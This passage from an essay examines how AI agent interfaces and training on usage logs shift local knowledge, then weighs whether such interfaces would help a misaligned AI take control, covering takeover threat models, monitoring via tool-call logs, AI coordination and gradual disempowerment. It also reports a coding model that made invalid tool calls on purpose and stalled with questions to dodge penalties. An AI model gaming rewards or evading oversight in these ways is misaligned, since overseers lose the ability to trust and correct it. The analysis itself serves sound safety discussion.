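| Tacit skill | Hearing that a bearing is about to fail | Not from a description, but perhaps from recordings |
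| Knowledge that arises only through action | Whether customers would pay extra for evening repairs | Someone has to try it |

Some knowledge seems tacit only because nobody has recorded it. If the shop noted when each customer arrived, a simple program could work out who tends to be late. What the mechanic hears in the bearing is harder to write down, because he couldn't say exactly what he is listening for.

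Recorded facts are the easiest to share, but owners hold many of them back. A typical official MCP server covers only 19% of the operations in the company's API. Procedures are harder to share because the right action depends on the circumstances. An airline, for instance, may decide whether a passenger can cancel based on the cabin, the time since booking and whether insurance covers the reason. An agent can't learn these rules from a list of tools that includes "cancel booking".

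*GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn such rules thoroughly if it has the right material. The researchers had a language model extract the rules from a system's written policies, program code and database structure, then combine them into increasingly hard practice tasks, such as changing a booking in a way that affects whether the passenger can still cancel. They checked each task by running it. Training on these tasks raised a fairly small model's score from 59% to 89% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Claude Opus 4.5, the much larger model that wrote the tasks, averaged about 90%. But an outside agent that connects to a company's server normally sees only the tool descriptions, not the policies or code used to create these tasks.

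### A model of who should control the shops

If knowledge that used to stay with local managers can move elsewhere, that may change who should make the decisions. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents an economic model of this question with two local managers and a headquarters, such as the managers of two bicycle repair shops and their chain's head office. Either headquarters owns both shops, or each manager owns her own. Everyone then makes efforts that no contract can specify in advance, such as getting to know the local cyclists, and afterwards they divide the profit. People try harder when they expect to keep more of what their effort produces, so the model compares how strongly each form of ownership rewards effort.

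The parties divide the profit using the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over the six possible orders in which the three can join one at a time. A manager joins last in two of the orders. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three she joins before headquarters and counts as working alone, because the managers can't cooperate without headquarters in the model. She therefore receives 1/3 of what her extra effort adds to the whole business, 1/6 of what it would add with only headquarters, and 1/2 of what it would add if she worked alone.

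The amount that her effort adds to the whole business is the same whoever owns the shops, so the comparison depends on the other two amounts. Let *v* be the value of her extra effort when she works with headquarters and they have only her shop. The model then needs two more numbers:

- λ (lambda) is the number of times more valuable effort becomes when headquarters directs both shops together, for example by sharing spare parts. It is at least 1.
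- α (alpha) is the share of *v* that she could still produce with her shop but without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose *v* is €60 and α is 0.2, so her extra effort would be worth €12 without headquarters. If she owns her shop, the effort earns her 60/6 + 12/2 = €16, plus her share of what it adds to the whole business. If headquarters owns the shop, she has nothing to work with on her own and loses the €6 from the second term.

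In Hayek's case, knowledge can't be transferred, and a shop is useless without the manager who knows it. Even if headquarters owns both shops, when it has only one manager on its side it can use only her shop. Directing the shops together then adds nothing to what headquarters and that manager can produce, and her effort earns €10 under central ownership instead of €16. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the shops. So if local knowledge can't be transferred, the business produces more when the managers own the shops (Proposition 2 in the paper).

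Now suppose AI makes the managers' knowledge transferable, and headquarters acquires it along with the shops. With one manager on its side, headquarters can run both shops, so her effort is worth λ times as much. She earns λ × 60/6, or 10λ euros, which is more than €16 if λ is above 1.6. For any values, central ownership rewards her effort more if

λ*v*/6 > *v*/6 + α*v*/2

Multiplying both sides by 6/*v* gives Proposition 1:

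λ > 1 + 3α

If joint direction doubles the value of effort, the manager earns €20 under central ownership, so the condition holds and central ownership is certain to be better. If it adds only 30%, she earns €13 and would try harder as an owner. Central ownership might still be better in that case, because it always gives headquarters stronger incentives.

Headquarters also has to be able to use what it knows. If it can handle information from only *K* of its *N* shops, the threshold becomes

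λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten shops and α still at 0.2, the threshold is about 1.24 if headquarters can handle all ten and 2.49 if it can handle five. AI therefore favours the centre by making local knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters process more of it. An MCP server inside the chain could help with both, since it sends each shop's bookings to headquarters in a form an agent can use.

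But the model treats everything a manager knows as one asset that either transfers or doesn't, while the repair shop's server would transfer the bookings but not the mechanic's ability to judge bearings by their sound. If the shop can't operate without that skill, Proposition 2 still applies to its owner, however many facts the server supplies. Headquarters may be able to do without the skill if it only prevents an occasional botched repair.

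The paper's evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s a central computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each shop stocked. In US retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Nearly all of this happened before language models existed, and chains also grow for other reasons, such as the power to demand lower prices from suppliers. The trend fits the model, but it doesn't establish how much of the rise came from moving knowledge to the centre.

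### Reasons for decisions to stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions might stay with people or machines on the spot. Physical skills and the ability to read faces are still hard to encode. AI trained on past cases can fail on rare ones, and a radiologist's experience of unusual scans matters most when a mistake would be dangerous. Instructions sent from a distance can also arrive too late, since a rover on Mars can't wait minutes for them and a trading program or a combat drone may have only milliseconds to act. Even AI systems can't write contracts that cover every possible event, so some may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens.

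Other reasons come from law or from what people prefer, not from efficiency. Competition law can block a merger, privacy law can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to matter in a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, but the legal limits will last as long as governments keep them.

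In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a discussion of their paper, Goldfarb questions how much of the knowledge is local. In a franchise, many local decisions already follow a manual, and the hard-to-copy skills, such as marketing and managing suppliers, are often at headquarters. If AI makes those skills transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb adds that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools for payments and logistics while leaving the business decisions to them.

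Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards from the centre, but think central control still works better where the gains from coordination are large. Which side is right about the two repair shops depends on λ. Sharing parts and moving customers between shops would help a little, and an independent owner with a good assistant might do nearly as well. An airline has more to gain from central control, because a late aircraft in one city disrupts flights in several others.

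Goldfarb's argument also depends on many people having access to capable AI, which he thinks is likely if several companies keep competing. But knowledge doesn't stay scattered if a thousand independently owned restaurants use the same assistant. Although each owner still makes her own decisions, one AI company's systems handle stock records and forecasts for all of them.

### Skills that nobody can write down

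Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also argue that AI is starting to capture tacit skill. *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, disputes this. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since they last met, but she couldn't list all the cues. A bank could record such meetings and train a model on them, but someone would have to choose what to record. The bank might keep the transcript and the loan's outcome but leave out the handshake.

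Self-driving cars are a good test of this argument. Polanyi thought that lessons in the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. He was right, but cars now drive themselves after learning from huge amounts of sensor data. Nobody had to put the whole skill into words, and the data was enough even though it left out much of what a human driver notices. The essay points out that the manager can't list her cues and that any recording is selective, but neither point shows that a machine couldn't learn her skill.

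Cosmos Institute accepts that cars can drive themselves, but replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving in a physical setting where few actions are possible. The bank manager has to interpret another person's intentions, using years of experience in the same community. She also takes part in the conversation, so her questions affect what she learns. And she will suffer if she misjudges the person.

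Part of that difference may be due to data. A car company can record millions of journeys, and it learns within seconds whether a manoeuvre was safe. A bank manager may decide a few hundred loans in her career, and a bad one can take years to fail. Her judgement would therefore be slower and more expensive to learn, but not impossible. The mechanic's skill is probably closer to the driver's, since a microphone could record thousands of wheels and the shop would soon find out which bearings had failed.

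Cosmos Institute's argument is stronger for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Akio Morita, a founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979 although the company's research kept finding no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Asking consumers more questions wouldn't have helped, since people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed. Driving doesn't contradict this, because millions of people already had the skill when machines learned it. On a smaller scale, neither the repair shop's owner nor any AI can look up whether customers would pay €10 extra for an evening repair, because nobody has offered them one.

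This limits what anyone can know in advance, but an agent could run the trial instead of a person. With permission to change the shop's prices and opening hours, it could offer evening repairs for a month and count the bookings. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an early experiment of this kind in 2025, in which Anthropic let a model make every key decision for a small shop. The shop failed to make a profit. Later models would probably do better, but they would still have to wait for customers to respond.

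*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, argues that AI can race ahead without people in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. A shopkeeper rearranging her shelves, by contrast, has several goals at once, and what she knows changes as customers react. A copy of her knowledge therefore goes out of date, and a single central AI would have the same trouble as Hayek's planner. The company wants each organisation to train a model on its own knowledge and keep updating it.

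Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it builds models for customers to adapt. Its remedy could also make knowledge easier to move. If the repair shop trained a model on ten years of the mechanic's work, some of his skill would end up in a file. The shop would own that file, and unlike the mechanic's ability to recognize faults by ear, it could be sold or stolen.

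### What a model can learn from records of use

Thinking Machines complains that most AI is trained in a handful of places and "then frozen", so it learns little from its work with people. That is a fair description of many models, but companies can also train models on records of what their agents have done. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, distinguishes two ways for models to learn to use tools, from the tools' descriptions and from recorded sequences of actions. A record can contain things that the owner of a service never thought to put in its description.

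A record of a single tool call can include the tool's name and input schema, what the agent was doing at the time, the input it sent, the reply, whether the call succeeded, and the time and tokens it took. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) describes a system that collects these details, has a model evaluate each call, and uses the evaluations to guide later calls.

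Suppose an assistant has booked 5,000 bicycle repairs for its users. The records might show that customers who complain of a creak and are booked in for "gears" often have to come back a week later for a full service. None of the shops' tool descriptions mention this. A model trained on the records could learn a little of what a mechanic knows without a mechanic explaining it, and could then suggest the full service straight away or ask where the creak comes from.

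In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from raw records when nobody has marked which attempts succeeded. They had a model, Qwen3-32B, explore GitHub, the note-taking service Notion and the database PostgreSQL through MCP, set itself tasks and attempt them. Most attempts failed. But an agent that fails at its task may still do something else correctly, so the researchers had a language model read each series of calls and replies and write down the task the agent had actually accomplished.

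They then worked out which steps had contributed to that task. After each step, a model estimated how probable the task description was, given everything up to that point. If *p* is this probability, the credit for step *t* is

credit*ₜ* = log *pₜ* − log *pₜ*₋₁

If an agent creates a database table, for instance, the description "create a table of customers" becomes much more probable, so the step gets a lot of credit. A mistyped request that returns an error gets little or none. The researchers trained the model on all the records, giving more weight to steps with more credit.

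The share of test tasks that the model completed rose from 9.5% to 18.2%. Ordinary training on the same records, without the rewritten tasks and the credits, raised it only to 10.3%. The raw records therefore contained something to learn, but the model needed those additions to learn much of it. The result was still modest compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 57.1% without any of this training. The agent had also made the records itself, by working in practice copies of the three systems, so it could learn from them how the software behaves but not the habits of people who had used it for years.

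The code-editor company Cursor goes further and trains its coding model, Composer, on users' interactions with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens of these interactions, treats users' responses as rewards or penalties, and adjusts the model. It then checks that the new version is no worse on standard tests and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

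A programmer who deletes Composer's edit may be applying years of judgement about what good code looks like, and the model can be trained on the deletion without her explaining it. In a comparison between versions, edits by the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small and reported by the company itself, but they were measured in real work rather than on a benchmark.

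The training also taught Composer unwanted behaviours. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the rewards. A model trained on people's reactions learns to do whatever earns good ones, but it doesn't always learn the judgement behind them.

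Records have gaps as well. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) notes that raw logs often don't show why something happened, and that judging whether an agent could have done better requires knowing what else it could have tried. The assistant's records may show that a customer came back after a gear repair, but not that the mechanic had heard a worn bearing and advised her to replace it, because he told her in the shop, where no agent was listening.

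### Who holds the records, and whether people object

When the customer's assistant books a repair, the shop and the company behind the assistant get different records. The shop's server can log the calls it receives. The assistant's application has the whole conversation, including which other shops the customer considered, why she rejected them and whether she complained afterwards. If the company stores these conversations, it can compare thousands of shops, while each shop knows only its own customers. The law and the company's terms with the customer largely determine whether it may train on the conversations, and the shop usually has no say.

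In Cursor's case, the agent's maker collects the records, and users working on many companies' code contribute to the same model. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would learn how each one works. A business that runs its own model on its own machines can keep all its records to itself. When a business uses an outside company's agents, most of its local knowledge will still never reach that company, but whatever passes through the agents might. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, local knowledge moves to the headquarters of the same business, whereas with agents some of it may move to a supplier.

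Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* that an AI could plan a whole economy only if someone captured an enormous amount of information missing from its training data. That would take a camera on every corner and a microphone on every person. People might refuse to allow this, as they have resisted such schemes throughout history, which Scott's work shows. Drago and Laine concede in a footnote that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well. Resistance to surveillance is therefore a better defence against central planning than against a takeover.

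A Meta programme tested this argument in 2026. In April the company told US staff that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, as part of an effort to build agents that can do work tasks by themselves, according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, and some feared they were training their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

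Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme stopped only after a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta called this a suspension and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it trained any models on the data. The protest won a small concession, but the security failure led to the suspension. Meta's staff understood better than most people what the recordings were for, and workers who are easier to replace might have found it harder to object.

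People have less reason to protest the way Cursor collects its records. Meta's employees got nothing in return for being watched, whereas Cursor's users get help with their code and produce training data whenever they keep or delete an edit. A customer also produces training data when she tells her assistant that the repair shop fixed the wrong thing on her bicycle, though her main aim is to get the bicycle fixed.

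## Whether this work would help an AI take control

Nobody in these examples is trying to help an AI take control. The customer wants her bicycle fixed, the shop owner wants bookings, and Cursor wants a coding model that programmers like. The argument that such people may be clearing the way for a takeover anyway has four premises:

1. To take control, an AI would have to use many systems whose workings only the people who run them know.
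2. Building interfaces for agents makes those workings usable by a stranger.
3. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could use the same interfaces.
4. The interfaces would still be open to it when it mattered.

The first premise is Lee's, and it reassured him because he thought the knowledge would stay scattered. One objection to the argument is that an AI would need only a few systems to take control. If so, the interfaces hardly matter, but neither does the scattered knowledge that reassured Lee. Another objection is that the interfaces convey too little, or that people would close them in time. In that case, his reason for reassurance still holds.

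### Who has made the argument

No published work seems to make the whole argument, but several writers have made parts of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, comes closest. It separates an AI system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, which determine what it may do with them. At the repair shop, the `cancel_booking` tool is an affordance and the scope of the customer's token is a permission.

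Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen both. Society would then reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which a capable enough AI has, or could get, the access it needs to cause a loss of control if it is misaligned or simply malfunctions. People could create this state by granting access, or an AI could create it by getting around its limits.

Stix and colleagues conclude that once society is in that state, most paths lead to a loss of control sooner or later, and they compare each deployment to a roll of the dice. If each of 100 deployments had an independent 1% chance of a disastrous fault, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is only an illustration, because Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and real deployments are not independent. Engineers learn from early failures, which lowers later risks, but a flaw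 in a widely used model could affect many deployments at once. Their "loss of control" also includes disasters that people could eventually contain, so it covers much more than a takeover.

Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point about motives in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes). He expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful "because doing so is profitable", and thinks this will leave people vulnerable. In *The slovenly wilderness*, Horning connects AI to Scott's work on legibility. He argues that AI's makers, like the builders of modern states, try to reshape the world to suit their tools and remove local knowledge. He worries about dependence and about people losing control over their own decisions.

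The claim that MCP servers, tool descriptions and similar interfaces remove the obstacle Lee relied on is an inference from these arguments and the evidence about the interfaces. Any judgement about how much sooner the interfaces might make a takeover possible is also an inference.

### How many systems an AI would need

Karnofsky's essay challenges the first premise. He argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each was only about as capable as a person, because there could be so many of them. Suppose that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of

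10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adapted these rough figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Even if the result is ten times too high, the developer could still run 30 million skilled workers, and their earnings could pay for more.

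To use their numbers against people, the AIs would need some property and servers that nobody could shut down. Karnofsky thinks they could get these from human allies whom they paid, deceived or threatened. The AIs could then earn money, do research and acquire equipment until they were stronger than everyone else. He thinks people will probably have put AI in charge of many machines and decisions by then, but he doesn't think the AIs would need this.

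Readers of Lee's Understanding AI essay raised the same possibility in the comments. One suggested that an AI that had a use for money could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Lee answered that somebody would still have to build and test things such as rockets, and that AI could do little to speed up those steps. Another reader asked what would stop an AI from persuading the people with the knowledge it needed to help it. Lee replied that this knowledge is often scattered across an organisation, and that employees couldn't put some of it into words even if they wanted to. He thought an AI might win people's help, but not much faster than a person could. He added that if a stranger began asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell its staff not to answer.

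Human helpers can bring local knowledge, though. An engineer who agrees to work for an AI already knows how his plant operates, so the AI doesn't need a description of it. This works well if the AI needs only a few places, but if it needs thousands, it has to recruit in all of them, and every recruit could go to the police.

Some people doubt that any AI could control something as complicated as the world. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, give this doubt a firmer basis in chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially, so better measurements and more computing power extend a forecast only slightly. Suppose the error doubles every *d* days. Measurements that are *k* times as precise then extend the forecast by

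*d* × log₂ *k* days

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Heninger and Johnson say that weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. They suspect that parts of human behaviour are also chaotic, which would make it harder even for a superintelligence to manipulate someone precisely over a long period.

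That limits prediction, but people routinely act without good predictions. In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's post, one reader pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball in places where she can still control it. Another suggested that an AI would choose plans that don't depend on predicting anything unpredictable. A third added that steering a chaotic system works only while you can keep checking and correcting it. People who can react faster may need much less intelligence to undo a small push, and Hayek's man on the spot is well placed to do that.

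A plan that depends on one decisive act might therefore need only a few systems, but staying in control requires a continuing supply of information and the means to act on it. Interfaces for agents provide both. An AI would also need people or machines to keep producing the chips and electricity it runs on after it had taken over. It could try to run power stations and chip factories itself, in which case it would need most of the knowledge that Lee had in mind. Or it could make people carry on with their jobs, as an occupying army orders railway staff to keep the trains running. It would then need people to obey it, but would need hardly any knowledge of how to do their jobs.

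So the first premise is probably too strong as an account of how an AI might seize control, but more plausible as an account of what it would need to keep control without people's cooperation. If Karnofsky is right that some allies and a safe base are enough to start with, Lee's objection offers less protection than he thought, and interfaces for agents also make less difference. But Karnofsky's AIs would still have to develop technology and build equipment. For that they would need slow experiments and specialists' know-how, so scattered knowledge might delay them even if it couldn't stop them.

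### What the interfaces would give a misaligned AI

The second premise fits some kinds of work much better than others. Interfaces help an agent find a service and operate it. In offices and online shops they mostly save it time and money, since strong agents can already use ordinary pages and most official MCP servers repackage an existing API. The biggest change is inside companies, where a single agent may now have access to records that used to be kept in separate systems. To manage without people, an AI would need to run factories, freight and power supplies, but few of the tools so far do this. None of them gives an agent practical skills such as a mechanic's ability to hear that a bearing is failing.

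Whether a misaligned AI could use the interfaces depends on whose agent it is. An AI from outside a company would need stolen credentials. It could then learn from the published descriptions what it can do with the account, though a capable AI could probably work out most of that without them.

A misaligned model that already works as the company's agent is in a much better position than an outsider, because it has an account, a set of tools and a legitimate reason to use them. Lee's point about suspicious questions doesn't apply, because the agent can get from a tool what an outsider would have to ask twenty employees for. An agent that matches invoices also raises no suspicion by reading them.

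People could instead use logs of tool calls to detect misbehavior, if they can tell whose agent made each call. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) quotes Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian, who said that if 100,000 employees' machines all use MCP to reach a company's systems, "your identity traceability is now a total disaster". He said this in 2025, and companies that manage agents' access centrally now have a single record of who approved what. But the record doesn't show an agent's purpose, and a misaligned agent might behave well for years.

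A rocket company and a chip company may use the same model, but firewalls keep the two copies apart. To combine their information, the copies would need the same goal and a way to work together unnoticed. Karnofsky assumes that AIs would coordinate against people and leaves the reasons for another essay. Copies of one model had the same training, so they are more likely to share a flaw than models from different companies. But they also have different instructions and information, and a flaw they share needn't lead them to the same plan.

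The third premise therefore holds for a single company whose own agent is misaligned. A takeover would also require many agents to be misaligned in compatible ways, or one agent to gain access far beyond the company using it. Interfaces make each agent more useful once it has access, but they do little to give different agents compatible goals.

### Rivals and defenders use the same standards

Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have adopted MCP, so a server that a company builds for one assistant can also serve competing assistants if the company allows it. The standard therefore gives no single AI an advantage over the others. An AI seeking control would benefit far more from a secret way to operate every company's software than from a public one that its competitors and the security services also have.

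Cyber defenders may benefit more than most from software rebuilt for AI agents. Olvera notes that a large American company typically uses dozens of security tools that are hard to connect because each has its own API. Keirstead said this had held back agents for cyber defence, and that MCP could greatly improve their work. Security companies announced about a dozen MCP integrations at one industry conference in April 2025.

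Even when attackers and defenders have equal access, faster interfaces can help the attacker, because people don't speed up with their agents. Suppose that a hostile AI needs ten days to work its way into a set of systems and a defensive one needs eight days to find and block it. If interfaces make both ten times as fast, they need 24 hours and about 19, so the defender still finishes first. But if a manager has to approve the block and takes two days to decide, a block that would have been just in time before is now almost two days late. The company can avoid this delay by letting its defensive AI act without her approval, but that gives one more AI a standing permission.

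Lee and one of his Understanding AI readers expect rival AI systems to help keep a dangerous one in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs protects people only if some of the AIs are on people's side. Having many AIs doesn't help if they have more in common with one another than with people and are willing to work together. A shared standard can't settle this disagreement, because it lets trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs reach the same systems. The outcome depends on how many of each there are and what permissions people have given them.

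### If the conflict is sudden

The fourth premise looks weakest in an open conflict. A company that believed an AI was attacking it would try to disconnect its agents, and a well-prepared one could do much of this within minutes. Without credentials, the AI could no longer get current information or send commands.

Businesses also lose less by disconnecting from agents if they all do it together. A repair shop that stops serving agents on its own loses customers to its rival, unless the rival stops too. A public emergency could get both owners to stop at once, which neither has any reason to do in an ordinary week.

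People might even disconnect before they have good reason to. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. His example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A rumour about a widely used model could lead thousands of companies to switch it off in a few days, even if the model had done nothing wrong.

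All this assumes that people notice. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares AIs that want to take over to the population before a revolution. Most people who would like to overthrow a government avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. Misaligned AIs might likewise do their work well, and so gain access, until they had a real chance of winning. Scattered incidents along the way might not make the world give up AI.

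His comparison also suggests obstacles for the AIs. Revolutions often fail because the plotters can't be sure who will join them, and each message they send risks exposing the plot. AI agents would have to solve the same problem while companies record many of their software calls. Even a surprise attack would have to continue after owners noticed it and began revoking access. Opponents could turn off the companies' own interfaces, so an AI would do better to depend on equipment it already controlled. In that case, the interfaces would have mattered only while it was preparing the attack.

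### If people hand over control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that no AI has to plan. People influence companies and governments through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but also because those institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, that reason would be weaker, and so would the threat of a strike.

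Each step can make sense to the person who takes it. A firm that lets AI handle its purchasing saves money, and its competitors have to follow or charge more. As the economy relies less on people, they have less money and bargaining power to influence politics. If AI also produces much of what they read and watch, they may find it harder to agree that anything has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

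*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly attributes gradual loss of control to the deep integration of many AI systems rather than to a single agent or defining event. This would still be a takeover in the sense that AI systems would gain control that people couldn't reverse, though no AI might have wanted it.

The four premises look different on this path. People put AI systems in charge of many kinds of work, so it no longer matters how few kinds a takeover would require. The AIs use the interfaces with their owners' permission, so they don't have to break in. A misaligned AI is also less necessary, because competition between employers could leave most people without influence even if every agent does what its employer asks. And there is no obvious moment for anyone to cut off the AIs' access.

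Interfaces contribute by making each handover easier. Once a firm has connected its agent to its order system, letting the agent negotiate with suppliers too takes very little extra work. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on competition and the replacement of human labour, so this role for interfaces is again an inference. The inference is modest, because AI can't replace a purchasing department until it can place orders.

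Jedlička thinks such scenarios leave out the people who would object. He argues that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only ever makes matters worse. In the past, people who disliked where a technology was leading have organised, changed laws and sometimes fought. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major social upheaval, possibly before the AI arrives.

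His list of social mechanisms includes some that support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, such as people's attachment to AI and their tendency to get locked into earlier choices. He doesn't estimate which mechanisms would be stronger. His paper is a good reason not to treat the drift as inevitable, but resistance would also have to come while people were still able to act on it.

### The attempt to remove Claude from the Pentagon

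In early 2026 a dispute between the US government and Anthropic gave some evidence of how easily an organisation can stop using an AI system it relies on. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused to accept such limits. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, the president told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was already part of military platforms.

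Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and that the company said it would challenge the decision in court. Two weeks later, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were stalling on the order to stop using Claude. Others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got people comfortable using AI. Recertifying systems without Claude could take months.

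According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on it takes much longer. Users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* (2026) thought replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months. Anthropic had won its $200 million defence contract only about eight months earlier.

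These estimates come from the first weeks of the phase-out and from people who mostly didn't want it, so they may be too long. The government was also acting over a contract dispute. If officials had believed Claude was attacking them, they would presumably have accepted far more disruption, and the stalling might have stopped.

In another respect, the case makes withdrawal look easier than it might become. The Pentagon was changing suppliers and could turn to other companies' models, such as xAI's Grok. It wasn't trying to do the work without AI, and it still employed people who remembered how they had done it before. Standard interfaces make it easier to change suppliers, since a new model can use the same tools as the old one. This reduces dependence on any one AI, which would help people deal with a single misaligned system, but it doesn't reduce dependence on AI in general. If anything,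 it increases that dependence, because people can more easily hand over the next task when they know a replacement is available.

Both sides of the argument about gradual loss of control can find support here. A government decided for political reasons to cut off a useful AI system, despite the cost and the objections of its staff. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of reversal. But many of the people who had to carry out the decision resisted it, even though the system had been in heavy use for less than a year. The same order would be much harder to obey after ten years, when fewer people would know the old way of working.

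### What an AI could build for itself

Even if all four premises are true, the argument is open to another objection, which is that an AI capable of taking over the world could probably write its own connectors. Agents already help to write most new MCP servers, and they already operate software from the screen and reuse the requests that web pages send. If people stopped writing interfaces, such an AI would only have some extra work.

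If an AI would need six months to learn, unaided, how to operate all the systems it wanted, descriptions written by people could save it at most six months, and less if many are outdated or cover the wrong systems. A more capable AI would learn faster on its own, so the descriptions would save it less time. Human work on interfaces may therefore bring a takeover forward without making one much more likely in the end.

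Six months could still matter, because an AI that has to explore unfamiliar systems will make mistakes that people may notice, and researchers would have longer to find ways of detecting or correcting misalignment. Ready-made interfaces might also let a less capable AI attempt a takeover that it couldn't have prepared on its own. The danger would then come sooner, although a weaker AI should be easier to stop.

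The objection works best against the second premise, because an AI can write a description itself. Permission is harder for it to get. Stix and colleagues think a future AI might get round its restrictions or persuade people to lift them, but it would run a risk each time, and the owner could take the access away again. Dependence is harder still to create, because an AI can't lay off the repair shop's receptionist or let a firm's accountants forget how to match invoices. People do these things for their own reasons, usually over several years. If their choices affect whether a takeover succeeds, and not only when, the effect probably comes from the permissions they grant and the skills they give up.

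Karnofsky thinks holding AI back has its own dangers. If people deliberately used only a little of the world's computing power for AI, the first AI to escape would have plenty left to rent and few rivals to compete with. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The same reasoning applies only loosely to interfaces, because an escaped AI couldn't use an undocumented booking system to multiply, as it could with spare computing power. But a company that refused to connect any agents to its systems would also have none to help defend them.

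Companies can avoid some of this trade-off by describing their systems fully and strictly limiting permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. An agent that matches invoices to orders needs to read both, but it doesn't need to pay anyone. Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last, because a firm that also lets its agent pay invoices will process them faster.
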